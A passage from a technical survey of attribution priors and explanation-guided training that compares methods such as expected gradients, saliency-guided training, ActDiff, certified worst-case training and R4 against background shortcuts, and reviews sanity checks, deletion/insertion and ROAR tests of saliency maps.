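Erion and colleagues call any differentiable penalty on an attribution map an "attribution prior". They object to basing such penalties on the input gradient because the gradient saturates. Integrated gradients avoid saturation, but using them made training up to 30 times slower in one earlier method.

Their alternative is expected gradients, the version of integrated gradients with random baselines:

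EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The baseline x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Because the expression is an average, random draws can estimate it, and Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example is enough for training. They shift the batch by one place so that each example's neighbour serves as its baseline. This adds one gradient computation per training step, and training uses many different baselines over many steps.

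A single draw estimates the attribution map very poorly. For the two-input network f at (1,1), with half the training data at (0,0), it gives (2,2) one time in eight and (0,0) otherwise. The average is the correct (0.25,0.25). However, the squared attribution of the background is 0.0625 on the average map but averages 0.5 over single draws, so penalizing single draws is not the same as penalizing the average map. This difference does little harm if the aim is to bring an attribution to zero, because the single-draw penalty can be zero only if the average attribution is too.

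Erion and colleagues tested three penalties, where φ is an attribution and φ̄ its average absolute value over the dataset:

| Aim | Penalty | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pixels have similar attributions | Σ \|φ(pixel) − φ(next pixel)\|, across and down | images |
| Related genes have similar attributions | Σ Wᵢⱼ(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)², where Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between two genes | gene activity |
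| A few features have most of the attribution | −2 × the Gini coefficient of φ̄ | health records |

### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Training can also make a network's maps tidier without including them in the objective. In adversarial training, each step searches for the small change to the image that raises the loss most, then trains on the altered image. In the networks that Bhusal and colleagues trained, this made gradient maps sparser but less stable, in that the maps changed more for a given change in the network's raw scores.

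They traced this to abrupt variation inside the network and added a smoothing block after an early layer. The block blurs each feature map, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original feature maps. The table gives results for input-gradient maps on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
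| Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity (Gini index) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability relative to output | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness (pixel removal) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| **ImageNette** | | | |
| Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| Sparsity (Gini index) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
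| Instability relative to output | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Faithfulness (pixel removal) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The smoothing block barely changed stability on CIFAR-10, and on both datasets the ordinary network had the most stable maps by this measure. On ImageNette, the full method produced slightly sparser maps and a better result on the removal test, but lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. That loss is hard to justify unless resistance to attacks is itself the goal.

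People liked the maps, though. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network had produced them. Average agreement with "I trust the model's classification" was 2.02 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 after adversarial training with smoothing. The networks that the students trusted more were about 10 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from both datasets in the study.

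### A simpler network or only a tidier map

A tidier map may mean that the network now depends on fewer or more robust features. It may also mean that only its gradients near the training images have changed, while its outputs on other images are much the same. Sparsity scores and people's ratings can't distinguish these possibilities because both are based only on the map.

The removal test that Ismail and colleagues ran on MNIST is also ambiguous. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with black background. For every gradient method they tried, accuracy fell faster after saliency guided training than after standard training. The training may have improved the pixel rankings, or it may have made the network depend on fewer pixels, which would make it easier to disrupt.

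Better evidence comes from data in which the researcher knows where the information is. Ismail and colleagues used ten artificial time-series datasets in which only certain values differed between the classes. They measured how precisely each map picked out those values compared with random rankings, where a score of zero means no better than random.

| Network | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, guided | Integrated gradients, ordinary training | Integrated gradients, guided |
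|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The rise in precision for the first two networks means their maps improved, since tidying a map in the wrong places would not raise its precision. The transformer's maps got slightly worse, which is a serious limit because transformers now dominate both language and vision.

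Results on real text were also mixed. On movie reviews, deleting the words with the highest gradients lowered the predicted probability by 0.240 after guided training and by 0.200 after ordinary training. On e-SNLI, the drops were 0.126 and 0.117. When the network received only the top-ranked words of an e-SNLI example, its predicted probability fell by 0.387 after guided training, an improvement on the 0.420 after ordinary training, but keeping random words instead lowered it by only 0.366.

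Erion and colleagues measured predictions directly and included controls. Their smoothness penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 85%, but on very noisy images the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one, so its behaviour had changed along with its attribution maps. The same penalty on plain gradients did not give this robustness. When they allowed accuracy to fall by only 1% instead of 10%, the gain in robustness was modest.

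The gene experiment has the best control. A network that predicted how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs did significantly better with a penalty based on a published graph of gene interactions than without the penalty. The advantage disappeared when the graph was randomised, so it came from the biological knowledge in the graph, not from smoothing alone. Applying the real graph to plain gradients also gave no significant gain.

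To test the sparsity penalty, they predicted ten-year survival from health records, training on only 100 patients and repeating the experiment 200 times. Penalizing expected gradients gave sparser and more accurate networks than the alternatives. A Gini penalty on plain gradients also increased sparsity, but the resulting networks predicted no better than those trained with ordinary weight penalties. Whether greater sparsity comes with better predictions can therefore depend on the attribution method used in the loss.

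### Tidy maps of shortcuts

None of these controls involves a shortcut, and there is a general reason to doubt that tidy attributions help with shortcuts. The table applies four of the criteria to the smooth version of the two-input example, p = σ(w1·x1 + w2·x2 − 4), for the three networks that fit the training data equally well. The smoothness and sparsity columns use integrated gradients at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), and the KL column replaces the lower-ranked input with 0.

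| Weights (w1, w2) | Double backpropagation penalty | Smoothness penalty | Gini coefficient (higher is sparser) | KL term at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4), both | 0.021 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| (8,0), object only | 0.041 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0,8), background only | 0.041 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0 |

Double backpropagation and smoothness favour the network that uses both inputs. Sparsity and the KL term favour the other two networks equally. Any penalty that treats the inputs alike must give the same value when the object and the background are swapped.

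Saliency guided training may even strengthen a shortcut. With weights of (3,5), the object has the smaller gradient, so the method replaces the object and trains the network to give the same answer without it.

### Searching for other rules

Ross and colleagues approach the problem differently. Instead of trying to describe the right map, they train several networks that follow different rules and let an expert choose:

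1. Train a network on the labels alone.
2. In each training example, mark every input value whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest one. They often used c = 0.67, which marked 2–5% of the values.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on its gradients at the marked values.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the maps stop changing.

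On the small coloured images with two valid rules, the first network learned the corner rule and the second learned the top-row rule. The third, barred from using either rule, did no better than guessing.

On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the iris measurements and did well on the training data but poorly on the test data. Later networks had smaller gradients on the iris columns and did worse on the training data but better on the test data. On Decoy MNIST, a single round of penalties raised test accuracy from 55% to about the level for digits without a patch. By the last round, some networks were using the patch again. The marks accumulate, so by then the penalties also covered pixels that earlier networks had used to classify the digits.

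These are the most direct successes against shortcuts without annotation, because the misleading feature was missing or scrambled in the test data. They depend on the first network using mainly the shortcut. In the smooth example, if the network had weights (0,8), the search would mark the background first and find the object next. With weights (4,4), the search would mark both inputs at once and leave the next network nothing to use.

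Someone still has to pick the right network, and accuracy on data with the same shortcut won't identify it. But comparing a few networks is less work than marking thousands of images. Ross and colleagues suggest that experts could start with the examples on which the networks disagree.

### Taking attributions from another network

A trained network can also supply the missing information. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) used an existing "teacher" model to compute a map of how important each source token was to each token of a translation. They then trained a new "student" model from scratch and inserted the map into its attention layers, for instance by multiplying the raw attention scores by it. The student receives the map as an extra input, so there is no attribution loss.

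The table gives BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The maps went into the layers that process the source sentence.

| Map given to the student | German–English | French–English | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Random numbers | 23.0 | 24.9 | 38.0 |
| Nearly diagonal | 21.6 | 24.1 | 37.3 |
| Input gradient | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 |
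| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |

Value zeroing removes one token's content from an attention layer and measures how much the other tokens' representations change. The random and diagonal maps lowered the scores, so the gains came from information in the teacher's maps.

But Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the teacher's maps from the correct translation and also gave them to the student during testing. The input therefore contained part of the answer, and the scores don't show that the student translates better, so they use the scores only to compare attribution methods. In a second version, they computed the maps from the teacher's own translations and measured how closely the student reproduced those translations. For German, the best map raised BLEU from 54.6 to 75.4.

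Even as a comparison of methods, the test may favour maps that are easy for a transformer to use over maps that describe the teacher accurately. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate transformer to predict each kind of map, and its accuracy in finding the three most important source tokens correlated with the student's BLEU score at 0.88 to 0.97. The score also depended on where the maps were used. Most maps lowered it in the layers that link the translation to the source, possibly because a fixed map no longer fits once the student chooses a different word.

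## The case for changing the network's behaviour instead of its map

If the background shouldn't matter, changing it shouldn't change the network's answer, and a researcher can train for that directly. The annotation mask still marks what is irrelevant, but it is now used to choose which parts of the input to alter, so there is no need to compute an attribution map. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue that attribution losses control a network only at the training examples, so it may still use the shortcut on other inputs.

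Some supporters of attribution losses accept part of this argument. Chen and colleagues, who train on subset-selection maps, acknowledge that agreement between a map and a mask doesn't prove that the network relies on the marked region.

### Swapping the background

*Noise or Signal* (2020) measured how much networks use backgrounds in ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40–50% of the original images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. The paper also used two test sets of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. In Mixed-Same the background comes from the same class as the object, and in Mixed-Rand it is random. The difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand measures how much a network relies on the background. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would be less fair, because cutting and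 pasting leaves artefacts that could also lower accuracy.

Training on such images works like training on CAIPI's altered copies. A waterbird pasted onto a forest background keeps its label, so the background no longer predicts the label.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates the process. A detector finds the object, and a generator fills the hole left by removing it. The method then chooses a kind of background at random and pastes an object onto one of the filled-in backgrounds of that kind. This requires a detector only during training. Cropping every image to the object would be simpler, but it would also require a reliable detector whenever anyone used the network.

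### Matching internal representations with ActDiff

A network can give the same answer to two images and still process them differently. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, therefore compare what happens inside. Their activation-difference loss, ActDiff, is

total loss = label loss + λ · ‖h(x_masked) − h(x)‖

Here h is the list of values in one layer of the network, before the activation function, and x_masked is a copy of the image with its background pixels shuffled. The network processes both versions and learns to represent them in the same way.

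Shuffling the background's pixels destroys its shapes without changing the overall range of brightness. The order is new each time, so shuffling adds no consistent artefact for the network to learn. But it preserves every pixel value, so the network could still use the background's average colour as a shortcut.

Viviano and colleagues tested ActDiff on artificial images with one or two crosses. In the training images, the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the label, but in the test images it indicated the wrong one. A network trained the ordinary way ranked every pair of test images from different classes in the wrong order. A network trained with ActDiff learned to count the crosses, as did one trained only on images with shuffled backgrounds. An adversarial version, in which a second network tries to tell the two representations apart, also learned to count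 them but was much harder to train. Two penalties on input gradients, the one from 2017 and GradMask, kept the network from fully adopting the shortcut, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. ActDiff also improved predictions on X-rays with a shortcut but did not reliably improve the maps.

### Training against the worst background

Random backgrounds may miss the few that mislead the network most. Heo and colleagues train against the worst one:

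total loss = label loss + α · max label loss at (x + m·ε), over all ε with no value larger than κ

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant values and 0 for the rest, so only irrelevant values change, and κ limits how far they can move. Finding the true maximum is too hard for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

- **Sampling** adds random noise to the irrelevant values and averages the loss.
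- **Search** moves the irrelevant values step by step in the direction that raises the loss. It usually finds worse cases than random noise does, but may miss the worst.
- **Certified bounds** carry a whole range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get a range that is certain to contain every possible output. Training then uses the worst end of that range.

The certified ranges are wider than they need to be. For the two-input network f, suppose the object is present and the background x2 can take any value from 0 to 1. Then z and the first ReLU unit both range from 1.5 to 3.5, and the second unit ranges from 0.5 to 2.5. The method treats the units as independent, so it calculates a minimum output of 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 and a maximum of 3.5 − 0.5 = 3, although f outputs 1 for every value of x2 in this range. The excess width grows with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend certified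 bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers.

### Which penalties detect the shortcut

A gradient penalty on x2 does not remove the shortcut from f, because the gradient is zero at both training inputs. Methods that test larger changes can detect the shortcut, but whether they do so at (1,1) depends on what they change.

Integrated gradients detects the shortcut at (1,1) only if the baseline removes most of the object as well as the background. The score changes only where x1 + x2 is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the straight path to (1,1) crosses that range only if the two baseline values add up to less than 0.75. The baseline (0,0) meets this condition and gives x2 an attribution of 0.5. The baseline (1,0), which removes only the background, gives it 0.

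Replacing the background runs into the same difficulty. With the object present, the score after replacing x2 by v is

f(1, v) = clip(1.5 + 2v, 0, 1)

This equals 1 for every v from 0 to 1, so no background within the normal range changes the answer. Replacing x2 = 1 with 0 would lower the score only if the object had also faded below 0.75.

The other training example is more useful. At (0,0), the score becomes clip(2v − 0.5, 0, 1), which rises above 0 once v passes 0.25 and reaches 1 at v = 0.75. So background replacement exposes f, provided it also adds the usual background to images without the object.

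ActDiff can detect the shortcut even at (1,1). Changing x2 from 1 to 0 lowers the inputs to the two ReLU units from 3.5 and 2.5 to 1.5 and 0.5. The output stays the same, but the distance between the two representations is √8, or about 2.83. Certified bounds also detect the shortcut there, because they are loose.

| Penalty on x2 in f | At (1,1) | At (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0 |
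| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Change in f when x2 switches between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ActDiff, same switch, inputs to the ReLU units | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Width of the certified range, x2 from 0 to 1 | 4 | 2 |

The object-only network gets 0 everywhere in this table. At (1,1), integrated gradients with a black baseline detect a shortcut that swapping the background misses, so training on behaviour is not automatically better than training on attributions.

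### What worst-case training achieved

Heo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with gradient penalties on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter. After training with a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but curved overall, so the vertical position still affected some answers. Adding a strong penalty on the weights straightened the boundary. Certified training gave a nearly vertical boundary without a strong weight penalty.

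They also proved results for Gaussian processes, a kind of model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Setting the gradient to zero at the training points removes the dependence on the shortcut only if the functions are very smooth. With robust training, moving the irrelevant feature changes the output by at most

2 · C · (α/β) · (largest possible move) · (largest output)

where α/β, unrelated to the loss weights, is larger for functions that vary more quickly. C measures the gaps in training: it is the greatest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any input to the nearest one that the model predicts well. Better robust training makes C smaller, so the functions don't have to be so smooth.

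Robust training has a weakness when many features are irrelevant. Suppose D shortcut features each equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If a linear model trains with random noise on the shortcuts, the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(D + K). For K = 10, that is 0.91 with one shortcut feature but 0.10 with 90. The noise averages out across the shortcut features, so the model can still rely on them together. This matters for images, where the irrelevant region can have thousands of pixels.

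The table gives worst-group accuracy. This version of Decoy-MNIST places the digit and a coloured decoy side by side in random order. The plant images show healthy and diseased leaves, with laboratory solution in the background. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and about half of the non-cancerous ones include a coloured patch.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
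| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Sampling | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Certified bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Certified bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Search and certified bounds beat the gradient penalty on all three datasets, but the largest gain came on Decoy-MNIST, from combining both kinds of loss. Heo and colleagues looked at the gradients to find out why. The gradient penalty had made the network insensitive to the decoy but had also weakened its response to the digit. Certified training had kept the response to the digit but left some sensitivity to the decoy, probably because the decoy fills half the image.

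The plant result is a less independent test of the method than it appears. The researchers had no photographs of leaves taken outside the laboratory, so they replaced the test backgrounds with a constant colour, which favours any method that makes a network ignore the background. Search raised accuracy on ISIC's non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9% to 65.4%, but lowered it on cancerous images from 79.6% to 71.7%.

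### Making the attributions robust

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, join the two approaches. They keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a whole region around each training example. Their objective, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), is

total loss = label loss + λ · max ‖m · ∇f(x + m·ξ)‖, over all ξ of length less than ε

The gradient on the irrelevant features now has to be small at the training example and at every point within a distance ε that differs from it only in those features.

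This limits behaviour as well as the map. If the gradient on the irrelevant features never exceeds δ* in that region, then by the mean value theorem, moving those features by up to ε changes the output by at most δ*·ε. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound, δ*·ε·(1 + ε/2), by adding a term for second derivatives. Their proof assumes that a small gradient implies small second derivatives, which is false in general, but the simpler bound doesn't depend on that assumption.

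For f, the penalty at (0,0) is 0 when ε is at most 0.25. When ε is larger, the region reaches the slope and the penalty jumps to 2. At (1,1), the penalty stays at 0 unless ε is more than 1.25. So R4 can detect the shortcut that the 2017 penalty misses, but only if the researcher chooses a large enough region.

R4, like the worst-case losses, comes in sampled, search and certified versions. Their formulas measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example. Used alone, they would not penalize a network whose slope on the shortcut is the same everywhere, so training also needs a penalty on the size of the gradient.

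The table again gives worst-group accuracy. Here Decoy-MNIST has the original small corner patch, and Decoy-DERM adds a similar patch to skin images.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 22.4% | 48.4% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| Certified bounds and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
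| R4, sampled | 88.9% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| R4, search | 89.5% | 70.5% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| R4, certified | 94.7% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 71.5% |

Ghitu and colleagues report 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods, but the gain is that large on every dataset in the table only if one picks the best version of R4 for each dataset. The certified version was the most consistent, but its accuracy dropped quickly when they changed the number of layers. The sampled version's results on the plant images had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs.

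They also tested the methods on film reviews, adding "spielberg" to every positive training review and "jonah" to every negative one. In the test reviews, the added word was chosen at random. A BERT network trained on labels alone had a worst-group accuracy of 0.1%. The 2017 penalty raised this to 64.7%, and the search version of R4 raised it to 83.0%.

Some of the success credited to annotation masks in earlier results may come from keeping the weights small. On Decoy-MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues removed more and more of the masks while keeping the weight penalty fixed. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed for the older methods, but it fell when the researchers changed the penalty. Certified R4 needed no weight penalty and failed only when it had no masks at all.

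Poor masks did more harm than missing ones. Enlarging the masks so that they also covered relevant features did the most harm, while shrinking them had little effect.

### A logical rule for locating parts

Attribution losses are still developing too. In *NeSySpec* (October 2026), Basciano, Antenori and colleagues compared several of them with a logical "grounding" rule. Their system checks aircraft specifications for errors, partly by comparing them with photographs. Under the rule, if the network detects an attribute, enough of its class activation map must lie on the part that the attribute describes.

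Let P be the network's probability for the attribute and ρ the share of the map inside the part's mask. The system converts ρ into a number L between 0 and 1, which is high when ρ exceeds a learned threshold. The truth of the rule is then

1 − P · (1 − L)

and training raises its average over images in which the part is visible. With P = 0.9 and L = 0.2, the truth is 0.28, so the penalty is 0.72. With P = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.08, because the network barely claims to have detected anything. Despite its logical form, the rule is an attribution loss, close to a penalty on energy share that grows with the network's own confidence. It doesn't alter the image or test whether the answer changes.

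On aircraft photographs in which people had outlined the parts, the map's peak fell on the right part 73.7% of the time with the rule. This was 59 percentage points above the 2017 gradient penalty, 70 above GradMask and 50 above a method by Pukdee and colleagues that learns from constraints on explanations. But a simpler loss, based on the share of the map inside the part, reached 73.9%. The rule's main advantage over that loss was stability. Across three loss strengths, at most one of its 25 attribute detectors stopped working, compared with an average of up to 5.7 for the simpler loss.

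The comparison favours losses on class activation maps, because it scores those maps, while the two gradient penalties train a different kind of map. It also gives little evidence about the networks' behaviour. A network that always gives the same answer would reach 92.6% test accuracy, so accuracy can't separate the methods.

### The need to choose a replacement

The best objection to the behavioural view is that changing the background requires choosing what to put there. A network trained on shuffled pixels has learned to ignore shuffled pixels, but may still respond to a real hospital corridor or a patch of grass. Swapped backgrounds look more natural, but they depend on the detector and the generator, and a pasted edge could become a new cue. Worst-case training requires choosing a range of backgrounds instead of a single one. If κ is too small, the range leaves out real backgrounds.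 For f, worst-case training misses the shortcut at (0,0) unless κ exceeds 0.25.

Text is harder still, because words can't change by a small amount. For the film reviews, Ghitu and colleagues replaced suspicious words with others from a list of known shortcut words, so the method needed that list as well as the masks.

A penalty on the input gradient doesn't require replacement values for the irrelevant region, which is an advantage when nobody can describe what that region would otherwise contain. However, it considers only tiny changes to the input. Integrated gradients and occlusion do require replacement values, and R4 requires a radius.

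## Do attribution maps report what the network uses?

If a method produces much the same map for any network, its maps can't show what a particular network relies on, however sensible they look. One basic test is therefore to change the network drastically and check whether the map changes.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions of this test. To gradually destroy what the network has learned, the first replaces its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from last to first, and makes a new map after each step. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so a method that explains how images relate to labels should produce different maps for it than for a network trained on the true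 labels.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when layers had random weights. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed nearly the same however many layers had random weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses neither a network nor training data.

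Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero for signed values almost as soon as the top layers changed, so someone who looked only at the map's brightness would have missed the change.

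Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the outline that survives when the weights are randomised to xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the factor in integrated gradients that doesn't depend on the weights. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution in every network, so the map of a white digit on black always has the shape of the digit. When they left out the factor, the visual similarity between the maps before and after randomisation fell by almost half.

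The same method did better on text. After randomisation, the maps of a BERT film-review classifier had a median similarity of about zero to the originals, with or without the factor. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions to the numbers in its vector, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues think the factor's effects largely cancel in that sum.

### The reply that the task matters

A network with random weights still responds to its input. If an image contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and accurate maps of the two would then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original tests wrongly counted this effect as a fault in the methods. Those tests used MNIST images, which contain one object, and ImageNet photographs, which usually have one in the middle.

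They designed tasks in which a trained network should use different evidence from a random one:

- Half the digits lost their bottom half, and the network had to tell whether a digit was complete.
- Some digits had a rectangle or circle added. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape.
- Each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

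Guided backpropagation passed all three tests. On the joined photographs, for example, its map of the trained network highlighted only the photograph that determined the label, while its map of a random network highlighted both.

This reply shows that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on the network, but not that they are accurate on ordinary photographs, where they may still fail to reveal that something has changed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more modestly that a carefully designed test may be too weak to separate one method from another, since the plain gradient also passed.

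How much a map changes when the network is randomised also depends on the type of network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scored this change for three networks that locate objects. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, and 5 and 1 on the other two. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and computes the ordinary gradient. The scores are rough, because the researchers assigned them by eye from 15 detections.

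Newer methods can fail too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, a convolutional network, and found that maps from a relevance method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the maps from before randomisation. Some similarity is reasonable because earlier layers kept their weights, but a map that hardly changes can't explain what the last layers do.

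If a method fails the test, that is a good reason to distrust it on that network and task. Passing is a much weaker reason to trust it, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass easily.

### Deletion and insertion

Passing the randomisation test requires only that the map change with the network. Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE, test whether its ranking predicts the network's behaviour. Rank the n parts of the image from most to least important. Deletion removes them in that order, and insertion adds them in that order to a blank image:

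deletion score = average over k of p(class | top k parts removed)

insertion score = average over k of p(class | only top k parts visible)

Here k runs from 0 to n. A good ranking gets a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score. The usual versions measure the area under the curve, which is nearly the same when there are many parts.

The table gives the formulas' values for the two-input network f and the object-only network at (1,1), with the output treated as a probability and removed inputs set to 0.

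| Network | Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | either order | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Object only | object first | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Object only | background first | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The right ranking gets the better score on both measures for the object-only network, but every ranking gets the same scores for f because either input alone is enough. The deletion score for f, 0.67, is the same as that of a wrong map of the object-only network. A poor score can therefore come from a network with redundant evidence instead of a poor map, so comparing scores between networks is risky.

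The scores also depend on what replaces the removed parts. Suppose a network outputs 3·x1 + x2 and the input is (0.1, 1). Setting x1 to zero changes the output by 0.3, and setting x2 to zero changes it by 1, so x2 should rank first. But the same amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to x1 as when added to x2, so under added noise x1 should rank first. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for linear models. Replacement with zero favours gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, while added noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

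The same instability appears in practice. On ResNet-50, the deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. The insertion ranking was more stable across 11 replacements, but this is worrying because the stability arises from starting with a blank or scrambled image, and about 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Insertion therefore mainly rewards maps that quickly make the image look normal to the network.

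The usual replacements all either removed information poorly or made the image unnatural. Filling the gap with a realistic generated picture doesn't solve this, because if a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, the generator may replace the snow with more snow and leave the evidence in place. Picard and colleagues instead generate an image that produces zero activity just before the network's last layer. This gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping the image natural, but every network needs its own image.

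A method can also be trained on the test used to evaluate it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a method that directly optimises smooth versions of deletion and insertion. High scores on those tests then show that the optimisation worked, and another test is needed to show that the maps are faithful. A completeness check is no better, because complete methods pass it automatically, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

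*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, from convolutional networks to several kinds of vision transformer. Even with a fixed procedure, the rankings of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Faithfulness correlation, another common test, barely separated the methods. It removes random sets of parts of the input and checks whether the attributions predict the change in output.

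### Removing features and retraining

When a network fails on an image with holes in it, the holes themselves may be the cause. Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, deals with this by training a new network on damaged images:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Remove the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 90%, from every image.
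3. Train a new network on the damaged images and measure its accuracy.

Under ROAR, low accuracy after retraining indicates a good map, because the removed pixels contained information that the task requires. Many popular methods did worse than removing pixels at random. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2025) reproduced this result for the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three image datasets.

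They blame much of this on negative attributions. Suppose grey fur counts in favour of "wolf" and against "husky", though both animals have it. Removing the highest-ranked pixels takes the fur out of the wolf images but leaves it in the husky images. The new network can then recognise huskies by their grey fur, so accuracy stays high.

Redundant evidence can make ROAR give a correct map a bad score, even without negative attributions. In the two-input training data, the object and the background always appear together. A correct map of the object-only network ranks the object first, so ROAR removes it from every example. A new network can still predict every label from the background, so the correct map gets the worst possible score. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which doesn't always show what the original network used.

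Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest, so that high accuracy indicates a good map. They also replace full retraining with brief training of the last layer alone, which is about 100 times as fast. This is an improvement because it keeps most of the original network, so the score depends more on the features that network computes.

With these changes, integrated gradients did best of the three methods on the small datasets. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of their test because they expected it on theoretical grounds. That argument is partly circular, since the test is meant to check whether that expectation is right.

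In the new test on ImageNet, integrated gradients did well on ResNet-50 but unexpectedly scored close to random on Swin-T, a vision transformer. One possible cause is saturation along most of the path from the baseline. Another is cancellation, as in the function (x1 − x2)², which is zero all the way from (0,0) to (1,1), so integrated gradients assign zero to both inputs, although removing either one changes the output to 1. Adding noise to the points on the path restored good results on Swin-T.

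### Planting features whose importance is known

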